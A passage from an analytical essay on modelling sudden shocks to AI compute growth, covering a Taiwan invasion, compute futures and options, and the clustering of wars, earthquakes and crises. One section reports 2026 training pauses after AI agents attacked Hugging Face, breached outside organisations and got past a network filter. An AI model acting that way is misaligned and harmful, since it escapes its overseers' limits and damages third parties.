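The probabilities also go out of date, because the period they cover gets shorter with each month that passes without an invasion. If 2026 ends without one and the rate is still 0.107, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 will be 10%, not 22%, and the chance before 2030 will be 27%, not 37%. Continuing to use the old percentages would in effect raise the rate every month. Using current market prices would be better than recalculating from the old rate, since they reflect what traders have learned since.

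### An invasion and a loss of chips

An invasion of Taiwan and a shock to compute could each happen without the other. According to the post, the Manifold markets probably don't count a blockade, which could stop chip exports without any landing. Taiwan's factories might also survive an invasion and become part of a peace settlement. American buyers would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, and an invasion would not in itself destroy the chips already running in Texas or Ireland.

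The correction is to multiply each event's rate by the chance that it cuts chip supply, and add the results. If 70% of invasions did so, and blockades without an invasion came at 0.05 a year and cut supply 40% of the time, the total would be

0.107 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.095 a year

All the numbers except the first are invented, and a forecaster would have to justify each of them. But the sum shows that the Manifold prices can give a rate near 0.1 only if most invasions stop production.

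The size of the loss is even less certain. The post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. On the first estimate, if production restarts 20 months behind and then grows as before, the lasting log loss is b × 20/12, or 2.31 in the example, which leaves production at 10% of its trend. If production grows 2.5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates for sales since 2024, the same delay leaves it at 22% of its trend. On the second estimate, AI compute would hardly grow during those 15 years.

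A forecaster should therefore model the invasion as a separate process, with its own rate and a wide distribution of production losses. Including it among the general shocks as a loss of half the installed chips would get its rate right but misrepresent its effect, which is to reduce production.

### An earlier forecast of derailment

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put numbers on several kinds of shock in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay that multiplies together the chances of ten necessary steps. Five of the steps are avoiding some event that would derail progress. Spread evenly over 20 years, their probabilities become these rates:

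| Cause of derailment | Chance by 2043 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | 0.018 |
| War | 30% | 0.018 |
| Pandemic | 10% | 0.005 |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% | 0.005 |
| Severe depression | 5% | 0.003 |
| At least one of these | 62% | 0.049 |

The essay's rate for war is a sixth of the Manifold rate for an invasion of Taiwan. The two figures need not conflict, because the essay's rate covers only wars that prevent transformative AI by 2043. If both rates were right and no other war mattered, one invasion in six would derail AI. But the market prices cover 2028 and 2029, while the essay covers two decades, so the rates might also differ because the danger is concentrated in the early years.

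Because shocks are defined by their result, the rates in the table are also not rates of shocks of any fixed size. A six-month delay pushes an achievement past 2043 only if it would otherwise have come within six months of the deadline. A halving of compute in 2030 might not stop a project due in 2035 from meeting that deadline, but could make one due in late 2042 miss it. The rates also depend on the essay's other steps, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. Regulation might slow AI gradually, in which case it belongs in the drift.

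Still, the essay openly states the chance of outside shocks, as the post on Taiwan recommends forecasters do. Its rates can serve as a rough lower bound on how often severe shocks occur, because many events that would halve compute would not count as derailing AI for good by the essay's standard.

### A jump-diffusion for the price of AI output

A market price can react to news within minutes, so it might reveal the danger of a shock long before any shock happens. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, has a jump-diffusion for the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the work of their models. With X as the logarithm of the price, the equation is

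dX = κ(θ − X) dt + σ dW + J dN

The last two terms are the same as in the compute equation. The first term pulls the price back towards a moving trend θ, so the effect of a jump fades. Xing sets the rate of this pull, κ, to 2.5 a year, which halves the remaining effect every 3.3 months.

Xing assumes three jumps a year, with normally distributed log sizes (mean +0.10, standard deviation 0.25). About two thirds of the jumps therefore raise the price. Around 15% of 10,000 simulated three-year paths contained a rise of more than 100%.

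The paper calls its parameters "calibrated" but doesn't describe fitting them to data. Xing writes that the price of output at the level of GPT-4 fell more than 40-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, which is a log change of −1.84 a year, whereas the trend in the model is −0.35. The slower decline may be deliberate, because Xing expects demand to overtake supply. If so, the trend is a forecast. The three jumps a year are also an assumption, so a compute forecaster couldn't use either number as an estimate.

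The upward direction makes sense for a price, because a sudden loss of chips would make tokens more expensive. A popular new application would do the same, and Xing's jumps include both. To estimate the lost compute from a price jump, a forecaster needs the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, losing half the available compute quadruples the price, and a jump of Xing's average size corresponds to a loss of 5%. Even with a perfect record of token prices, the forecaster would have to separate jumps caused by lost supply from those caused by new demand.

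### Futures on chip rentals

No regulated American exchange yet offers futures on the price of compute, though several companies want to open a market for them. CME Group (2026), which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, announced in August that it would launch two futures contracts on 5 October, pending regulatory review. They would track the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, using indexes from the data company Silicon Data. Each contract covers 730 hours, about a month of one chip's time, and settles in cash, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

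The launch was delayed. On 21 September the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) extended its review by 45 days to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. In November 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the regulator would take at least 60 more days. The CFTC had not announced this decision, which would delay the first trades until at least early 2027.

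The regulator mainly worries that rental prices are hard to observe and that a few large suppliers could manipulate them. Companies negotiate much of their chip rental in private contracts, so an index may not represent what buyers pay. CME objects to the delay, complaining that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is also waiting for approval of contracts based on a rival index (Newcomer, *Compute Crunch?*).

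Even a busy futures market would reveal little about shocks. A futures price is roughly the average rent that traders expect, adjusted for risk. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and there is a 5% chance that a shock will double the rent by next spring. The futures price should then be about $2.10. It would also be about $2.10 if traders expected the rent to rise slowly by 10 cents, without a shock.

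The price of an option would distinguish the two cases. The right to rent at $3 next spring is worth about five cents if there is a 5% chance of a $4 rent, and nothing if the rent will certainly be $2.10. The prices of options to rent at many different rates would show the whole distribution traders expect, including its tail. CME's announcement covers only futures, but Newcomer mentions a start-up, Liquid Compute, that has applied to open an exchange for compute options as well.

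### The risk premium in option prices

Options on compute would still overstate the danger of a shock that makes people poorer, because buyers pay a premium for protection against disasters. The rate implied by option prices is larger than the true rate λ:

implied rate = λ × E[e^(−γG)]

Here G is the log change in people's consumption when the shock comes, and γ is their risk aversion, which determines how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as they get poorer. If a shock cuts consumption by 29%, Barro's average, and γ is 4, the implied rate is 3.9 times the true one. A true rate of 0.03 worldwide disasters a year would then give an implied rate of 0.12.

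The premium also distorts sizes, because the worst shocks get the most weight. Suppose γ = 2 and log consumption losses follow the one-sided exponential with η = 3, so they average 1/3. Option prices then imply an exponential with parameter η − γ = 1 and a shock rate multiplied by η/(η − γ) = 3, so shocks seem three times as frequent and their average log loss seems three times as large. If γ were 3 or more, disaster insurance would have no finite price in this model.

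For compute, the correction depends on how much a loss of chips hurts the wider economy. If halving the world's AI chips cut consumption by only 5%, the implied rate would be 23% too high at γ = 4, which is a smaller error than most others in this section. The error would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin made this correction for the American stock market in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (2011). They used a model of investors' preferences to connect the distribution of stock returns implied by options with the true distribution of consumption growth. After the correction, options implied smaller probabilities of extreme outcomes than researchers had estimated from the history of national economies.

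The history of world wars may exaggerate the danger to a modern economy, or option traders may give too little weight to disasters that none of them has lived through. The prices don't show which is right, and the same doubt would apply to options on compute, whose traders would have even less experience of a crash. An exchange also might not pay out after a world war.

### How much the rate matters for a date

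The methods above give a wide range of about 0.03 to 0.2 large shocks a year. How much that uncertainty matters depends on how fast compute is growing.

If every shock is a halving, the hundredfold increase from the previous section takes 3.37 years on average in the example when shocks come at 0.03 a year, and 3.69 years when they come at 0.2 a year. That difference of less than four months is much smaller than the year and a half separating the averages for growth of 3× and 5×. The chance of at least one shock before the increase is reached changes far more, from 9% to 48%, and so does the chance of a very late arrival.

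If compute grew only 1.4× a year, the same two rates would give 14.6 and 23.3 years. A forecaster who expects fast growth can therefore use a rough arrival rate when reporting a median date. One who expects a long slowdown, or who has to report the chance of a serious delay, should draw the rate from a distribution, such as the one implied by fifteen years without a shock. That forecaster should also show how the answer changes if the rate is based on chip slumps or market odds instead.

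## What the assumption of independent shocks requires

The compute equation needs more than a rate and a size. It also treats shocks as unrelated to each other, to the calendar and to how far AI has advanced. This assumption of independence combines five claims, and any one can be false while the others hold:

- The chance of a shock does not depend on when earlier shocks came.
- The arrival rate stays the same over time and at every level of compute.
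- The size of a shock does not depend on its date or on the level of compute.
- Shocks are independent of the small continuous noise.
- Shocks to one input, such as chip supply, are independent of shocks to another, such as investment.

Merton states all of these assumptions except the last. He assumes that arrivals of important news are "independently and identically distributed", that successive values of Y are too, and that the jump term dq is independent of the Brownian motion. He expects a share to have active and quiet periods but assumes their timing is random, so in his model a busy month does not make another more likely. In a 2002 paper, Kou also assumes that the arrivals, sizes and noise are independent of each other, and notes that this could be relaxed. Neither model needs the assumption about different inputs, because each describes a single price, but a forecaster who models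 compute as several inputs, each with its own shocks, does need it.

Compute here means the installed stock of AI chips, except in the example with three inputs, which concerns the computation available for training.

### A constant rate that nobody knows

Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to rates of 0.02 and 0.18 shocks a year. The average is still 0.1, as in the invented example. With a known rate of 0.1, the chance of two or more shocks in five years is 9.0%. With the uncertain rate it is 11.6%, the average of 0.5% at the low rate and 22.8% at the high one. The chance of no shock also rises, from 60.7% to 65.6%.

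The spread grows with the length of the forecast. If the rate has mean m and standard deviation s, the number of shocks in t years has

variance = m × t + s² × t²

Here s is 0.08. Not knowing the rate raises the variance by about a third over five years, from 0.5 to 0.66, and more than doubles it over twenty, from 2 to 4.56.

Shocks within each run are still independent, but they look contagious to someone who doesn't know the rate, because each one is evidence for the higher rate. A shock tomorrow would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 90%, and the expected rate from 0.1 to 0.164 a year. Five years without a shock would instead lower the expected rate from 0.1 to 0.070 a year. *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* describes a similar effect in seismology. With a limited sample of past intervals, the estimated wait for the next earthquake grows the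 longer there is no earthquake, even if the true process is Poisson.

The forecaster can fix this by drawing the rate once for each run, like the other uncertain parameters. The mean time to a hundredfold increase stays at 3.50 years.

### The timing and size of wars

War is the shock with the longest record. In the 1940s, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson claimed that wars break out as a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one new war every 1.91 years.

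The gaps between outbreaks were consistent with a constant rate, and the sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths were consistent with independent draws from one power law. The sizes passed their test by a wider margin. Data simulated from the fitted power law matched it worse than the real wars did in 78% of simulations, compared with 13% in the equivalent test for timing.

Clauset also checked whether the sizes of wars depend on their dates. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars take this "long peace" as proof that the world changed after 1945. Clauset kept the real dates of all 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the historical record. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a peace at least as long and as free of large wars.

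The danger may have changed despite that result, because the rate of large wars halved and the test could not distinguish that change from luck. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century to become statistically convincing. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach that point only a few decades sooner. The record therefore rules out a dramatic change in the rate but not a change by a factor of two, which is already within the range of rates a careful forecaster would use.

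World totals can also hide clustering between particular countries. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from the end of one conflict between two states to the start of their next. It counted threats and shows of force as well as wars, for a total of 2,369 intervals between 1816 and 2014. An exponential curve, which a constant rate would produce, explained 69% of the variation in how common intervals of each length were, while a power law explained 92% and held for intervals from about 250 days to 55 years.

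For pairs of states that fight again within 55 years, the fitted curve gives a rate of new conflict of about 0.43 a year one year after their last conflict, and 0.08 a year ten years after it. This decline doesn't prove that one conflict causes the next, because some pairs of states are always hostile and others rarely quarrel. A mixture of pairs with different constant rates would also produce many short intervals and a few very long ones.

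The two studies are compatible because the sum of many unrelated streams of events looks like a Poisson process even when each stream is clustered. But a forecaster of AI compute mostly cares about one or two pairs of countries. Recent hostility between two countries is evidence of a higher rate of events for that pair, and worldwide statistics are a poor guide to that rate.

### Earthquakes and their aftershocks

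Earthquakes don't occur independently of one another, because large ones cause aftershocks. Seismologists therefore remove the aftershocks and model the rest as a Poisson process. Ben-Naim, Daub and Johnson (2013), in *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes*, examined 1,770 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more between 1900 and 2012. They removed as aftershocks any that came close enough in space and time to a larger earthquake, which left 1,255.

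Ben-Naim and colleagues then compared the variance of the intervals with that of simulated random sequences. With minimum magnitudes of 7.0 to 7.2, the full catalogue was more clustered than chance would explain, but removing the aftershocks eliminated most of the excess. The 17 earthquakes above magnitude 8.5 remained anomalous. Only one random sequence in 300 was as uneven, mainly because the real record has a gap of almost 40 years. The researchers did not consider this strong enough evidence to conclude that great earthquakes cluster. The 8.5 threshold had drawn attention only because the record looked odd there, and allowing for small errors in the measured magnitudes made the anomaly much weaker.

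*The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) cites a finding by Luen and Stark that whether an earthquake catalogue looks Poisson once aftershocks are removed depends on the removal method, the catalogue, the range of magnitudes and the test. Removing events that occur close together also tends to make any record look less clustered.

For a compute forecaster, merging each cluster into a single shock with the combined loss, as with the Gulf data-centre strikes of March 2026, is better than removing the aftershocks, because aftershocks destroy chips too. Suppose main shocks come at 0.07 a year, every shock soon sets off another 0.3 on average, and each halves the stock. The total rate is then 0.07/(1 − 0.3) = 0.1 a year. After merging, shocks come at 0.07 a year with an average log loss of 0.99, so losses are rarer and larger but long-run growth is unchanged.

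Merging a cluster of events into one shock works only if the cluster is short compared with the forecast. A year of strikes can count as one shock in a ten-year forecast, but a decade of recurring crises can't. Long clusters are also the hardest to detect. Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, simulated clustered records of 110 years. In one version, an average of three 15-year clusters began per century, and events occurred at a rate of four a decade within them. The overall rate was 0.12 events a year. The standard test for a Poisson process missed the clustering about 60% of the time. A stronger test missed it 20 to 30% of the time, depending on how typical the record's average rate was.

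At 0.12 events a year, a 110-year record contains about 13. The AI record is fifteen years long and contains no large shock, so the failure to find clustering in it is not evidence that shocks are independent.

### Financial crises and the noise around them

Financial markets offer far more data, and their jumps clearly cluster. In *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (2010), Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven use a model in which each jump in a stock market raises the rate of further jumps, both in that market and in others, before the rate drifts back down. They found that jumps in the United States and elsewhere make further jumps in the same market more likely. Jumps in the United States also spread quickly to most other markets, but the evidence that jumps elsewhere spread to the United States was much weaker.

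*Contagion Risk in Banking* studied monthly failures of American national banks from 1880 to 1936 and concluded that an initial failure could lead to others if the authorities didn't step in. AI companies that owe money to each other, or that depend on the same few lenders and cloud providers, could spread losses similarly. However, much of the clustering in share price crashes happens within days or weeks, so a forecast of compute over several years can count a month of crashes as one financial crisis.

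Crises also cast doubt on the independence of shocks and ordinary noise. A boom pushes investment above its trend and may itself cause the crash that follows, as happened in part with the chip industry's slump in 2001. In the example, the typical deviation from trend after two years is 0.25 × √2 = 0.35 in log terms. If compute is that far above trend when a halving strikes, it ends up 0.34 below trend, a shortfall of 29% rather than 50%. A model that draws booms and crashes separately omits this link and produces too many paths that crash without having boomed.

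Assuming that shocks are independent of ordinary noise causes little error when the noise is small. Noise typically moves log compute by about 0.07 in a month. Even if every shock came in a month when noise also lowered log compute by that much, a shock that would have cut the stock to 50% of its level would cut it to 47%. A forecaster can usually ignore this dependence for the installed stock of chips. It matters more for chip purchases, which can vary much more from year to year.

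### The training pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training after their AI agents misbehaved. The pauses were short and destroyed no chips. In the invented example, two weeks without growth would leave compute about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a pause in research would cause a smaller loss if compute kept growing. But the pauses show how forced stops arise, and the process looks very different from Merton's.

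On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

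OpenAI then had to pause again. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

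If such pauses came independently at a rate of one a year, the chance of three or more in a given three months would be 0.2%. This figure overstates the case against independence, because the three months were picked out in hindsight, as was the anomaly at magnitude 8.5. Still, the incidents had an obvious link, since all of them involved agents that could get past the limits set for them.

There are two explanations, and they lead to different forecasts. The first is contagion, in which an incident makes companies search their systems more carefully and react more strongly to what they find, so one pause leads to another until attention fades. The second is that the models had become capable enough to cause such incidents. In that case, the rate would stay high, or rise with the next generation, even if one pause did not influence another.

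OpenAI's rules support the second explanation. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. A company that requires stricter controls above a set level of capability is more likely to pause as its models become more capable. Better safeguards could make pauses less likely again, so the rate need not keep rising. Three pauses are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

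The companies' pauses were also not independent. Both had run capable agents in cyber tests that turned out to have real targets, and rivals that train and test their models in similar ways will have similar accidents. A forecaster who modeled each company's pauses separately would underestimate how often several companies pause at once.

### AI progress and the risk of a war over Taiwan

If AI progress changes the chance of an invasion, a model that assumes a constant rate of war has an error that grows as AI advances. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is mainly about a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI, but it acknowledges that AI developments could also change China's view of whether and when to invade.

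Some of the reasons the post gives would make the rate vary over time even if AI had no effect on it. Observers sometimes name 2027, the centenary of China's armed forces, as the year by which China wants those forces to be ready. China's leaders may also see an opportunity in the next few years, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country.

The case for a link with AI rests mostly on scenarios. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider an invasion or a blockade because the United States has more compute. In another scenario that the post mentions, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. In both, the motive grows with the perceived value of AI. But China also has reason for restraint, because it depends on Taiwan for much of its own compute and would probably struggle to run the captured factories. No observed behaviour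 yet shows which effect is stronger. AI seems more likely to raise the rate than to lower it, but the size of the increase is unknown.

The prediction-market rate of 0.107 invasions a year already covers wars of every cause, so a forecaster should split out the AI-related part rather than add a separate risk. If a quarter of the rate came from rivalry over AI and that part doubled, the total would rise to 0.134 a year. That increase is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would not stay small if the AI-related part kept doubling.

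The damage could depend on AI as well. According to the post, Chinese chip plants would have a good chance of surviving a war that isn't mainly about AI, but if leaders came to see AI as decisive, they would probably attack chip plants and data centres. The same invasion would then destroy installed chips as well as production. But new plants outside Taiwan would reduce the loss. If Taiwan's share of production fell from 90% to 50%, losing all of Taiwan's production would mean a log loss of 0.69 instead of 2.30.

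### Rates that change with time or capability

If the rate of shocks depends only on the date, the number of shocks still follows the Poisson formula, with λt replaced by the area under the rate curve. If the rate rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.18 a year over five years, the expected number of shocks is 0.5, as with a constant rate of 0.1, so the chance of two or more is again 9.0%. Only the timing changes, with the chance of a shock rising from 3.5% in the first year to 15.1% in the fifth, compared with 9.5% in every year at the constant rate.

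For a rate that depends on the state of the system, climate economics has a ready model. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*, include a single jump in the productivity of clean technology. Its arrival rate is

rate = ϱ × κ

where κ is the stock of knowledge that research has built up and ϱ is a constant. More research therefore brings the breakthrough sooner on average, without fixing its date. A second jump, which reveals how severe climate damage will be, has a rate that rises with temperature between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming. Barnett and colleagues keep the sizes simple. Each jump has several possible outcomes, with probabilities that don't depend on when it happens.

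The proportional rule would be a mistake for compute, because compute grows too fast. A rate of 0.01 a year that quadrupled each year along with compute would exceed 10 a year after five years, and at least one shock would be practically certain by then. A safer rule raises the rate by a fixed amount, such as 0.032, each time compute quadruples. The temperature rule is a better pattern for forced pauses. The rate would be low below some level of capability, rise across a range above it, and then level off at a ceiling.

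State dependence also links shocks to each other. If the shock rate depends on compute, halving compute lowers the rate by 0.016, so one shock makes the next slightly less likely. If the rate depends on capability, losing chips hardly changes it, because the trained models survive.

The exact formulas for dates no longer apply, but the simulation requires only one extra step. The forecaster draws candidate shocks at the highest rate the model allows, say 0.2 a year, and keeps each with a probability equal to the current rate divided by 0.2. When the current rate is 0.05, the forecaster keeps one candidate in four on average.

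### Three inputs that fail together

The compute available for training is the product of how much companies spend, how much compute each dollar buys, and the share of that compute they are allowed to use for training. A financial crisis could halve spending, a supply failure could halve the compute per dollar, and a government order could halve the permitted share. Suppose halvings of each factor occur at a rate of 0.1 per year.

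If the shocks are independent, the product of the three inputs is halved an average of 0.3 times a year. Losing seven-eighths of it takes three halvings, which have a 19% chance of happening within five years. If every shock halves all three inputs at once, a single shock causes the same loss, and the chance rises to 39%. A war over Taiwan might be such a shock, since investors could flee, chip prices could double and the government could take capacity for military use.

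To model cases in between, the forecaster gives each input its own stream of shocks and adds a common stream that hits them all:

rate for each input = own rate + common rate

The middle row of the table sets both at 0.05 a year.

| Shocks to the three inputs over five years | No loss | Lose at least 7/8 | Lose at least 63/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 22% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Half from a common stream | 37% | 25% | 3.4% |
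| All from a common stream | 61% | 39% | 9.0% |

The average log loss is 1.04 in every row, so a forecaster who checked only long-run growth would see no difference. The ordinary average of the surviving share is misleading, because it is 47% with independent shocks and 65% with common ones, which makes common shocks look safer when they are more dangerous.

The calculation is right only for inputs whose effects multiply. The effects of chips and electricity don't, because half as many chips need half as much power. If one event halved both, computation would fall by half, not by the three quarters that multiplying gives.

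### When a richer model is worth the trouble

Self-exciting and regime-switching processes both drop the assumption that shocks arrive independently. In a self-exciting process, each shock temporarily raises the rate of further shocks. In a regime-switching process, the rate switches at random between low and high levels. Both need extra parameters, such as how much the rate rises and how long it stays high, and a short record isn't enough to estimate them.

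The difficulty arises even in the simplest case. All the models below average 0.5 shocks in five years. The last row uses the earlier aftershock example and assumes that the aftershocks follow quickly.

| Model | No shock | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 0.1 | 60.7% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Known rate rising from 0.02 to 0.18 | 60.7% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Unknown rate, 0.02 or 0.18 | 65.6% | 11.6% | 3.2% |
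| Shocks that set off aftershocks | 70.5% | 11.3% | 4.8% |

An unknown shock rate and real contagion between shocks give almost the same chance of two or more shocks. Only a long record, or the exact dates of many shocks, could distinguish the two explanations.

A self-exciting model is worth using when there are dozens of events, they still cluster after the forecaster merges those that share a cause, and the model predicts new events better than a Poisson process with a changing rate. *Financial Contagion as a Self-Exciting Point Process* sets up this kind of comparison for days of extreme market losses, using Poisson processes with constant and varying rates as benchmarks. A regime-switching model needs a record that covers several changes between calm and danger. Wars and chip-plant disasters are too rare to meet either standard for AI compute. Training pauses might eventually be common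 enough, if companies report their dates and causes consistently.
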